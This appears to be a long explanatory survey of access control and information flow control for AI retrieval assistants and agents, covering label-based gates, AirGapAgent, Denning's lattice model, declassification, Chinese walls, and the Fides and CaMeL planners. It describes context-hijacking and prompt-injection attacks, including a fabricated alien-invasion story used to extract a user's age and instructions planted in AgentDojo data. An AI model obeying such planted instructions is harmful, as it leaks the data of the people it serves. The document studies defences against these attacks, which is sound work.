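The gate uses six facts to decide access. Three are about the requester: the role they are acting in, the context of that role (such as medical or administrative), and their assignments, which in a clinic are the patients they work with. The other three come from the document's label: the roles that may receive it, its sensitivity tier, and its subject. The seven tiers include "public", "clinical standard" and "financial". Only public and internal documents require no assignment, because they are not about an individual.

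For a requester *r* with active role *ρ* and a document *d*, the rule is:

permit(*r*, *d*) = valid(*ρ*) ∧ (*ρ* ∈ roles(*d*)) ∧ (¬personal(*d*) ∨ subject(*d*) ∈ assignments(*r*))

The gate allows access only if the requester's role is valid in its context and appears on the document's list. If the document is about a person, the requester must also be assigned to that person. Ordinary role-based access lacks this assignment check, so any doctor could open any patient's chart.

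Suppose Dr Rao asks a clinic's assistant what Ms Lind's last blood test showed. The search returns the identifier of a lab report in the clinical standard tier, which doctors and nurses may receive. Dr Rao is acting as a doctor in the medical context, so the role is valid, and "doctor" is on the tier's list of permitted roles. The tier also requires an assignment, and Ms Lind is one of Dr Rao's patients. The gate permits the request, the system fetches the report, and the model can summarise it.

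Dr Berg, who works at the same clinic but does not treat Ms Lind, then writes: "Urgent, I'm covering for Dr Rao. Show me Ms Lind's blood test." The search finds the same report. Dr Berg's role is valid and on the list, but Ms Lind is not among Dr Berg's assignments, so the gate denies access and returns the rule that caused the denial. The system can then withhold the document silently or give the model the reason. Giving the reason helps an honest user, but it may confirm that the document exists.

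The claim of urgency made no difference because the gate never receives the wording of the request. Thornton and colleagues exclude it so that no phrasing can widen access. The wording still affects which documents the search finds, but not whether the requester may have them. But if Dr Berg is covering for Dr Rao, the refusal is a mistake, and someone has to update the assignments before the assistant can help.

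Because the gate ignores the wording of a request, it also misses most of the information available to the assistant about the request's purpose. If Dr Rao asks for help with a letter about Ms Lind's broken wrist and the search returns Ms Lind's mental health assessment, the gate permits it because Dr Rao is her doctor. The gate detects a change of purpose only when the user's role also changes, such as when a doctor acts as an administrator.

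### When models write the labels

Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 requesters, which gives 2,520 pairs of requester and document. The policy allowed 259 pairs and prohibited 2,261, and the gate followed it in every case. This shows that the software applies its rules correctly, as expected of a short fixed procedure, but not that the rules are good. The test covered only the access decision, so it did not measure whether the order of search results leaks anything.

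Few organisations could label every stored file by hand, so Thornton and colleagues had six models write the labels, running one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and text, along with definitions of the tiers and roles and instructions to grant as few roles as necessary. The gate then applied the model's labels in place of the human ones.

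| Model | Tier correct | Access list correct | Prohibited requests permitted (of 2,261) | Allowed requests refused (of 259) | Decisions that varied over five labellings (of 2,520) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
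| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models assigned the right tier to 78% to 86% of documents but reproduced the whole access list for only 23% to 80%. When Thornton and colleagues restored the human labels one field at a time, they traced every wrongly permitted request to the access list.

A wrong access list does not always cause a leak. If a model wrongly adds "nurse" to a list, a nurse still needs an assignment to that patient to open the document. GPT-5.4 produced the worst access lists but permitted the fewest prohibited requests, because its labels were often too strict. It also refused 39% of requests that the policy allowed, which would make the assistant close to useless for many staff.

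With Sonnet 5's labels, the gate permitted 289 requests, including 64 that it should have refused. Those 64 were only 2.8% of the prohibited requests, but they made up 22% of the permitted ones because most combinations were prohibited.

When each model labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions also changed, depending on the model. An organisation that labels its files once would therefore adopt a policy that depends partly on chance. This variation is more dangerous when it affects prohibited requests, which accounted for none of GPT-5.4's 40 unstable decisions but 9 of GPT-5.4-nano's 13. The OpenAI models ran with randomness reduced where possible and the Anthropic models did not, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two companies.

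A majority vote over the five labellings did not solve the problem. With Opus 4.8, the vote still permitted 33 prohibited requests, compared with 34 to 57 for single labellings. With Sonnet 5, it permitted 66, more than any of the five labellings alone.

In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases involving HIPAA. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based answer in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. With so few prohibited cases, its true error rate on them could plausibly be from about a third to three-quarters.

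### Why a document's content does not settle who may read it

Thornton and colleagues argue that better models would not fix the access lists, because a document does not show who should have access to it. Reading a document gives good evidence of its sensitivity tier, which describes what the document contains, but an access list records someone's decision about who ought to receive it. Nothing in a lab report shows whether the clinic lets its nurses see lab results, and HIPAA does not specify which nurse may open which patient's record.

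One objection is that the models lacked a complete policy, not the ability to apply one. Their instructions included some rules, such as that only doctors may see mental health records, but left other access lists to the models' judgement. If the clinic had written down the permitted roles for each of its 21 document types, a model could probably have applied them much more accurately. This is largely compatible with the argument, since a person would still decide who gets access and the model would only match documents to that decision. Thornton and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar approach in which a model drafts the descriptive labels and an accountable person approves the access list.

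The measured error rates are less certain than the argument. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single annotator, so they cannot separate a model's mistakes from choices on which two competent people might differ. For example, a second annotator might have given nurses access to records that the first reserved for doctors. Measuring how much a model's labels vary when it repeats the task doesn't require correct human labels, but this measurement also lacks a human comparison. People who labelled the same 105 documents five times would probably contradict themselves occasionally too.

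### Giving the model only what the task needs

Privacy Conductor gives the model everything relevant that the requester may read, while AirGapAgent gives it only what the task needs. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) designed AirGapAgent for personal assistants that deal with outsiders, such as one that books a restaurant table for its user. They were concerned about an attack they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation to make disclosure seem appropriate. In one example, the restaurant tells the assistant that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age.

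AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, receives the user's task *t* and personal data *U*, and selects the data the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and receives only that selection:

*U*_min = *M*(*t*, *U*)

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*_min)

The outsider's question *q* goes to the second model, *A*, but not to the minimiser, *M*. A question containing a story about aliens may cause the second model to reveal everything it has, but it can't influence what the minimiser selected. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, as a doctor's office might, the agent can ask the user to approve the request.

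Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on eight tasks, using 20 invented people with 26 pieces of personal data each. They measured privacy as the share of inappropriate questions for which the agent protected the data, and utility as the share of appropriate questions it answered correctly. On an easier part of the test, hijacking reduced the privacy of an ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent's fell only from 97.2% to 96.7%. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent's privacy fell further, from 97% to 87%, but the ordinary agent's fell to 31%.

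The results without an attack are more relevant to leakage in good faith. On the full test with Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent raised privacy from 88.5% to 96.8% and lowered utility from 91.6% to 83.9%. It prevented most of the leaks that occurred without it, but the agent also failed to answer more questions that it should have answered. These results come from early 2024 models, and current ones might do better both with and without the design.

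The minimiser depends heavily on a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced descriptions such as "book a table" with a general field such as "schedule", average privacy without an attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Office requests are often vague. If a purchasing manager writes "help me with the gearbox supplier" instead of asking for "a status update for the gearbox supplier", the minimiser has no basis for judging which information the task needs.

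Withholding data also doesn't prevent the second model from guessing. During hijacking attacks, the minimiser always withheld whether the user had a pet when the task didn't require it. Yet when the second model had to answer in its own words, it declined only 30% of the time, so it presumably made up an answer in many of the other cases. The outsider may believe a made-up answer, even though it isn't a disclosure. Some guesses are better informed, because an email address often reveals a person's name.

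Thornton and colleagues object that a model still makes the central decision in AirGapAgent, so the result can vary like any model's judgement. Bagdasarian and colleagues accept that a language model provides no formal guarantee. They also used Gemini Ultra to label which information was appropriate, and it labelled holiday preferences as suitable for a job interview because an employer might need to plan shifts.

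Unlike Privacy Conductor, AirGapAgent checks whether the assistant may use an item for the current task. An organisation could combine the two, using a fixed gate to remove what the user may not read and then a minimiser to remove what the task doesn't need. The minimiser's mistakes could then expose only material the user already had permission to see. Adapting the minimiser to office search would take work, since it would have to judge long emails instead of 26 short facts.

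### Adapters for each level of access

A retrieval gate does not help if developers have trained the model on confidential documents, because the model can repeat them without a search. Some researchers therefore put each group's knowledge in an adapter, a small set of extra model weights that software can switch on or off. *AdapterSwap* (2024) found that models predicted restricted text much worse without the matching adapter. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues use an adapter for each security domain, a set of records that require the same credentials. For users with access to several domains, the researchers activate the relevant adapters, merge them, or train another adapter on the combined data. Training an adapter for every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations.

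Merging adapters avoids this but doesn't guarantee separation. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, conclude that their merged adapters are a way to organise knowledge, not to isolate it strictly. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use a secret key to select an adapter that either reveals personal data or masks it. Their software chose the correct adapter every time in their tests, but anyone who steals a valid key can use the revealing adapter until the organisation revokes the key. They also exclude misuse by authorised users from the threats their method addresses.

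Adapters are better suited to knowledge that rarely changes than to a mailbox, because adding or removing the contents of an email may require new training. A gate can apply a changed access list at the next search.

### What gates leave open

Privacy Conductor labels whole documents, so it cannot release part of one. If a record contains a diagnosis and a billing code, a billing specialist receives both or neither. The purchasing manager has the same problem with an email that gives delivery dates in one paragraph and discusses dropping the supplier in the next. Software can hide individual fields in a structured database, as *Beyond Document Retrieval* describes, but someone would have to label each passage of ordinary text. Thornton and colleagues expect finer labels to be more precise but more expensive to produce.

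Gates also do little about aggregation. If an employee may read the director's calendar, the recruitment page and the seating plan, a gate permits all three, and the model can infer the redundancies from them. Privacy Conductor doesn't consider earlier requests, which keeps its decisions predictable but prevents it from detecting that someone already has two of the three clues. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* argues that systems need separate rules for combinations of data. These rules could cover known dangers, such as combining salaries with names.

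Most gates check only the person asking, although other people may read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking everyone involved before any content reaches the model. If Bob writes to Alice and copies in Charlie, the assistant could use only documents that all three may read. Liu applies a similar rule to an assistant's memory. Each item has an audience *A*, normally the people present when the assistant recorded it. The item can enter a conversation only if all the conversation's viewers *V* belong to that audience (*V* ⊆ *A*). If the system cannot identify the viewers, it uses only public items.

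In Liu's test, none of the 200,000 contexts the system assembled under this rule contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of contexts from a search that ignored audiences. The result depends on identifying people correctly, since linking an email address to the wrong person would give that person access to someone else's memories.

Checking every recipient's permissions would stop the purchasing manager's assistant from revealing the plan to the gearbox supplier, but it would also block most of the status update, because the supplier has no permission to open the manufacturer's internal files, including those with the delivery dates. To send anything useful, the manager would need a way to release the dates without the plan.

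## The theory of labels that follow information

An access gate checks permission once, when someone asks to read a document. The reader can then copy the contents into a message or a file with a wider audience, and the gate cannot prevent this. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) points out that people who let someone read their data cannot control how the reader distributes it. They could give the data only to programs they trust, but every program that receives it later must also be trustworthy, and nobody can check them all in a large system.

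Information flow control attaches a label to data. Software copies the label to anything derived from the data and checks the label before the data goes anywhere new. If the purchasing manager's draft used the email about dropping the gearbox supplier, the draft would carry that email's restrictions even if it repeated none of the email's wording. A draft based only on the delivery dates would not carry them.

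### Labels and the order between them

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave the theory a general form. Every file, message or variable has a security class, which its label records. *A* → *B*, read as "*A* may flow to *B*", means that information of class *A* may enter an object of class *B*. The operator ⊕, called the join, gives the class of anything derived from two sources. If a program combines information from classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores the result in an object of class *B*, the flow is secure only if:

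*A*₁ ⊕ *A*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a set of these categories, from the empty set to all three, and information may flow from class *A* to class *B* if *B* includes every category in *A*. A report that draws on a medical file and a financial file has the class {medical, financial}. It may go into an object of class {medical, financial, criminal}, but not into one of class {medical}.

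Denning showed that a few reasonable requirements make the classes a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two elements have a well-defined join:

- Information may always flow within its own class.
- If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, then *A* → *C*. Otherwise two permitted steps would add up to a forbidden one.
- Two different classes may not each flow to the other, since one of them would be redundant.
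- There is a lowest class, such as public information, that may flow anywhere.
- The join is the least upper bound. Both *A* and *B* may flow to *A* ⊕ *B*, which may flow to any class that both *A* and *B* may flow to.

Because of the last requirement, a combined label keeps every restriction of its sources and adds no others. Software can also check the combined label against a destination without keeping a list of the sources, because the result is the same as checking each source separately.

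Two well-known models from the 1970s use such an order. The Bell–LaPadula model protects military secrets. A program with clearance *P* may read an object of class *A* only if *A* → *P*, and may write to an object of class *B* only if *P* → *B*. A program with secret clearance therefore cannot read top-secret files or write to unclassified ones. Biba's model protects integrity. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) summarises it as the rule that untrustworthy data should not influence an action that requires trustworthy input.

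Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, explains that the ban on writing to lower levels is aimed at programs. An official with top-secret clearance must still be able to write a press release, and the organisation trusts the official to keep secrets out of it. But a malicious program running with the official's access could put them in. A retrieval assistant is also a program acting for a person. A company may trust the purchasing manager to keep the plan quiet without trusting everything the assistant does with the manager's access.

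### Information that flows without being copied

Denning also identified implicit flows, in which a secret affects what a program does even though the program never copies it. For example, if *b* starts at 1 and the program runs the instruction "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0", anyone who sees *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was 0, even when the program did not change *b*. Similarly, a manager might tell an assistant to send a supplier its monthly update unless the company has decided to drop that supplier. If the update doesn't arrive, the supplier can guess that it is being dropped.

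Software that updates labels while a program runs can miss these flows. Denning gives an example by J. S. Fenton, in which *a* is secret, and *b* and *c* are public and start as false:

1. If *a* is false, set *c* to true.
2. If *c* is false, set *b* to true.

If *a* is true, step 1 does nothing, so *c* stays false and public, and step 2 sets *b* to true. If *a* is false, step 1 sets *c* to true and labels it secret, and step 2 does nothing. Either way *b* ends up equal to *a* but keeps its public label, because the software changes an object's label only when it writes to that object.

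Denning's solution is to analyse the program before it runs, including the branches it may not take, and add the missing label changes. This doesn't work for a language model, which has no such branches to inspect. A cautious designer can instead assume that whatever the model writes depends on everything in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption by default.

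### Noninterference

Labels are a means of controlling information. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a goal for such controls, which they called noninterference. They describe a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, and let ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ be what user *u* sees after it. For a group of users *G*, let *p*_G(*w*) be the same sequence without *G*'s commands. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′:

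⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*p*_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ

In words, the members of *G*′ see exactly what they would see if *G* had done nothing. It follows that changing the secret inputs cannot change what an unauthorised observer sees. If *w* and *w*′ differ only in *G*'s commands, then removing those commands leaves the same sequence, so:

⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*p*_G(*w*)⟧ᵤ = ⟦*p*_G(*w*′)⟧ᵤ = ⟦*w*′⟧ᵤ

In the gearbox example, *G* could be the directors who filed the plan and *G*′ the supplier. Noninterference then requires the supplier to receive the same update whether or not the plan exists. An update fails this test if, because of the plan, it includes advice to look for other customers or is merely vaguer about next year's orders.

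Noninterference can be too strict a standard. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides, describes a system that scrambles a secret message with a random string and shows an outsider only the result. If the string is truly random, the outsider learns nothing about the message. The system still violates noninterference because the message affects what the outsider sees.

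Noninterference also does not cover aggregation, which Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude. All staff may read each of the three clues to the redundancies, so showing an employee all three breaks no rule.

The definition also doesn't determine which groups an organisation should keep apart. Goguen and Meseguer argue that a system's designers should first establish its users' security needs, because these differ between organisations. In the terms of contextual integrity, someone has to identify the norms before software can enforce them.

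### Reader sets

A reader set is a label that lists the people who may learn the data, which suits office documents well. A larger set is a weaker restriction, so information with reader set *S* may flow to an object with reader set *T* only if *T* ⊆ *S*. This means that nobody outside *S* gains access. The join is the intersection, because a person may read text based on two documents only if that person may read both:

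*S*₁ ⊕ *S*₂ = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

Before an assistant sends a text based on *n* documents to a set of recipients *R*, a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks that:

*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Microsoft gives the example of a user named Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, so its reader set is {Alex, Priya}. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but is not authorised to see the figures early. Its reader set is {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both emails, the reader set of any reply it writes is:

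{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent must not send him the reply without asking Alex. It must not send the reply to Priya either, since the text might repeat something from Marco's email.

The result changes if Priya copied Marco on her email:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent can now reply to Marco without asking. Alex has permission to read both emails in either case, so a check on Alex's permissions would give the same result both times. The policy engine does not rely on the model to judge what is confidential, but it also does not examine the reply's content, so in the first case it would stop even a reply that only thanked Marco for his message.

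Some of the gates in the previous section already compare documents with everyone in a conversation, but only before the model sees the documents. A label allows the same check later. For example, Alex might ask for a private summary of both emails and decide an hour afterwards to forward it to Marco. If the summary kept its label, the software could still detect the problem.

The check also needs an accurate list of recipients. In Myers and Liskov's example, the label on a shared printer has to include everyone who can use it, since any of them could read the pages. An office mailing list presents the same difficulty, because its members may change without the sender noticing.

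### Releasing information on purpose

Combining reader sets never adds readers. To let more people see the result, someone has to declassify it, which means making a deliberate, authorised decision to release it to people its label excludes. Alex declassifies the reply to Marco by approving it.

Most useful systems need to release some information that depends on secrets. Even a password checker does this, because each rejected guess rules out one possible password. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), note that all practical systems for information flow control therefore have a way to weaken restrictions. In earlier systems, this required a program that everyone trusted. Their decentralised labels instead let people release their own data, but not anyone else's.

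A decentralised label records an owner for each restriction, along with the readers that the owner allows. Suppose the logistics department owns the delivery dates and lets the purchasing manager read them, while a director owns the plan to drop the supplier and lets the manager read that. A draft that uses both has the label:

{logistics: logistics, manager; director: director, manager}

The draft may go only to people whom every owner allows. That is the intersection of the two reader sets, which contains only the manager. If logistics adds the supplier to its own set, the intersection is still:

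{logistics, manager, supplier} ∩ {director, manager} = {manager}

Logistics cannot release the director's plan by accident. But a text based only on the delivery dates has just the first restriction, so the manager can now send it to the supplier, provided that the software writing it has not also read the plan. A draft label consisting of the single set {manager} would not show whose consent the manager needed.

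Myers and Liskov also describe a medical study in which patients, researchers and the makers of a statistics program do not fully trust one another. A trusted program removes the patients' names and passes the records to the researchers, who let the statistics program read them. The program combines the records with its makers' private database, so the results carry both the researchers' and the makers' restrictions. Once the makers lift theirs, the researchers can publish the results. The makers cannot publish the patients' data, because their program is a reader of it and not an owner. Publishing the results is acceptable only if the study has enough patients that nobody can work out an individual's details.

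In Microsoft's example, Alex can approve the release of figures that came from Priya, just as people can usually forward emails they receive. Under decentralised labels, by contrast, if Priya owned the figures, Alex would need her consent or the authority to act for her. That would protect Priya better, but Alex might have to wait for her reply before answering Marco.

### Who can trigger a release

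Attackers may try to exploit a system's ability to declassify information. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe an attack on a password checker that is allowed to reveal whether a guess is correct. The attacker overwrites the stored password with another secret, then uses the checker to test guesses about that secret. In an office, an attacker might get a confidential plan copied into a file that the assistant is allowed to release as delivery information.

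Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a property that rules out such tricks. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither whether the system releases information nor what it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a short program, where *z* is secret and *y* is public:

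if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the release happens, and one who can change *z* controls what is released. The release is robust if the attacker can change neither. Integrity labels can mark which data an attacker might have influenced. An attacker who interferes with a robust system learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer can judge the intended releases without considering every possible attack.

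Strict robustness would block many honest requests. If Marco's email asks for the sales figures and the agent proposes sending them in response, Marco has affected whether the release happens. Myers and colleagues accept that full robustness is too restrictive for many systems, so they add an operation called endorsement, which explicitly treats untrusted data as trusted. Alex could endorse Marco's request by reading it and deciding to act on it.

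Robust declassification does not prevent accidental leaks. Microsoft has published a sample rule that allows a chat message to be sent without asking the user, provided that everything that influenced the message is trusted. The rule allows this even if some members of the channel are not permitted to read the content. Costa and colleagues say that a release in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". This is doubtful for a retrieval assistant, because a user who asks for a status update may not know what the model has put in it. If the system treated all internal email as trusted, a rule like Microsoft's would let the agent post Priya's figures in a channel that Marco reads.

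### The Chinese wall

The labels described so far restrict where data may go. Under a "Chinese wall" policy, what a person has already read also limits what they may read next. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), based their model on rules for financial analysts, who may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. At the time, the UK Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the force of law.

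The model sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict classes. A person may read a file *o* if, for every confidential file *o*′ they have already read:

company(*o*′) = company(*o*) or conflict class(*o*′) ≠ conflict class(*o*)

Suppose a firm has two competing oil companies as clients. A new analyst may read either company's files. Once the analyst has read a file about one, the system refuses access to files about the other. The analyst may still read files about a bank, because it does not compete with either oil company.

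A fixed access list cannot fully reproduce this policy. Suppose a colleague who works for Oil Company B falls ill and a manager wants the analyst to take over. The manager needs to know which files the analyst has read, but the list shows only which files the analyst was allowed to read. The firm also needs at least as many analysts as it has clients in its largest conflict class.

The reading rule alone still lets information pass indirectly between competitors. One analyst might work for Oil Company A and a bank, while another works for Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's files only if they cannot read any other company's confidential files. Information that no longer reveals which company it came from is exempt.

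Sandhu objects that an analyst who had read the files of two clients could then write nothing. He instead applies the writing rule to each running program rather than to the person. The analyst may work for both the bank and the oil company, but each program acting for the analyst handles only one of them. Sandhu also disputes Brewer and Nash's claim that the Bell–LaPadula model cannot represent their policy correctly. He labels each file with the set of companies whose information it contains, and forbids any label that includes two competitors.

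Under Sandhu's approach, an analyst using a retrieval assistant would have a separate session for each client, with no shared context or memory, like the separate accounts for the human resources officer's two roles. The analyst would still remember what each session contained, and Sandhu acknowledges that no computer system can stop a determined consultant from passing on secrets by telephone.

An assistant also makes it harder to say when a person has chosen a client. An analyst who asks a general question about oil prices might receive a passage from Oil Company A's confidential files. If the system counts this as reading the file, the search software has in effect chosen the client and shut the analyst out of Oil Company B. If it doesn't, the analyst has inside knowledge of Oil Company A and can still read Oil Company B's files. The search could avoid both problems by leaving out the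 confidential files of competing clients until the analyst has chosen between them.

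## Information flow control built into AI agents

Since 2025, several research groups and companies have built labels into AI agents. Most of these systems surround the model with the same loop, which Microsoft sums up as labelling data, propagating the labels and checking them before acting.

### The common loop

Each tool returns its result with a label. For a mail search, the label might list the people who may read each email and state whether its source is trusted. When the result enters the model's context, ordinary software updates a running label for the whole context. If *R* is the context's reader set and *S* is the result's, then:

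*R*_new = *R* ∩ *S*

The context also becomes untrusted as soon as any untrusted result enters it. When the model proposes a tool call, the call inherits the context's current label. A policy engine compares that label with the tool's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The tool's result is also labeled, and the process repeats.

Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant reads an email about delivery dates that the gearbox supplier also received. The supplier is in the context's reader set, so the assistant may send the supplier an update. If the assistant then reads the email about dropping the supplier, the supplier is no longer in the set, and the policy engine blocks the update even if its wording is unchanged.

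The loop treats anything the model writes as possibly influenced by everything it has read. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to another. But a language model computes each word from its whole context, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a stream of tokens that may combine several sources. The confidential email might affect the update through a paraphrase, a hint or an omission. Asking the model which sources it used would not establish whether the email had an effect, because the answer would also be model output.

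The policy engine must also consider what a proposed call will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so a check on the running label alone would allow it. The paper's system combines the running label with the label the tool is expected to add, and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

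### Fides and its hidden variables

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built this loop into a planner called Fides. A planner is the part of an agent that chooses the next step. Fides consists of a language model and ordinary code that controls the model's input.

Each label has an integrity part (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality part, which can be a reader set. The policy for a tool can apply either or both of two rules:

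- A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is in the information's reader set.

The integrity rule protects against prompt injection, and the confidentiality rule limits what can leak if an injection succeeds or the model makes a mistake. A policy can also set different rules for each argument of a call. For example, it might require an email's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the email's text to be based on an untrusted web page.

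With the basic loop alone, one email from an outsider makes the whole context untrusted and blocks many later actions. Fides avoids this by hiding content from the model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, the software stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as #read_emails_0, so the context's label does not change. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and the software substitutes the content when it makes the call. Fides can also hide individual fields, so the model might see an email's date but not its text.

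Variables are enough for a request such as "send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack", because the model can forward the emails without reading them. A summary requires some model to read the text, and Fides uses a quarantined model, a language model with no access to tools. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. The planning model writes an instruction such as "summarise these emails" and names the variables. The quarantined model reads their contents, and the software stores its answer in a new variable that carries the combined label of everything it read. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could still make the summary wrong or empty, but it could not make the quarantined model send anything.

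Some tasks require the planning model to know what the data contains. For example, a user might ask the assistant to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. The model can read a variable's contents, but the running label then becomes more restrictive. Fides can limit this effect by forcing the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Fides records the type of answer in the label, and a policy may accept a one-bit answer where it would reject free text.

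This makes good sense against prompt injection, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. It is riskier for confidentiality, because one bit can reveal a secret, such as whether the company is dropping a supplier. Small answers also add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts Fides to agents that operate a computer screen. It had to let the planning model check yes-or-no variables to make Fides work at all, and it capped the number of steps because unlimited questions could eventually reveal everything.

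### What Fides guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run on the stored data. Let *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ mean that two versions of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that:

if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

Under explicit secrecy, changing the secrets cannot change anything public if the agent takes the same steps. Secrets can still affect which steps the agent takes, so a missing monthly update could reveal the plan to drop the supplier without violating explicit secrecy.

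Noninterference would rule this out too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. Once an agent had used a tool that can read secrets, it could essentially no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct, that the policies cover every tool that can send information out, that the tools accurately report what they read, and that an observer cannot learn anything from timing or the size of network messages. Fides treats the user's request as trusted and public unless someone assigns it another label. That default does not suit confidential requests. If a user types that the company is considering acquiring Fabrikam, the confidentiality rule would allow a web search containing the word "acquisition".

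### Fides on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It also has attack tasks, in which an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared Fides with a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context. Both used GPT-4o. The table leaves out attacks that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successful.

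| Planner | Policies enforced | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack with either planner, but hiding content let the agent complete more tasks under them. Averaged over the four environments, enforcement reduced the basic planner's completion rate from 84% to 42% and Fides's from 61% to 50%. Hiding content did not help in the travel environment. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so enforcement did not lower the basic planner's completion rate there, while GPT-4o sometimes mishandled Fides's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger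 reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic planner doubled from about 8 percentage points to 16.

Hiding content can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, the agent is told to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In some runs, the agent saw the amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions, decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

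These results provide little evidence about confidentiality. In the tests, Fides hid data only when the data's integrity label was more restrictive than the context's, regardless of its confidentiality label. Fides did apply the confidentiality rule to tool calls, treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. But the tests did not measure how well the planner works when the hidden material is confidential, as it usually would be for an assistant that searches company files.

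### CaMeL and a plan written before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the system and is the fullest account of it cited here.

Before any tool runs, a privileged model writes a plan for the user's request as a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model never receives the tools' output. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. To extract information from ordinary text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which returns a structured value such as a name or an address.

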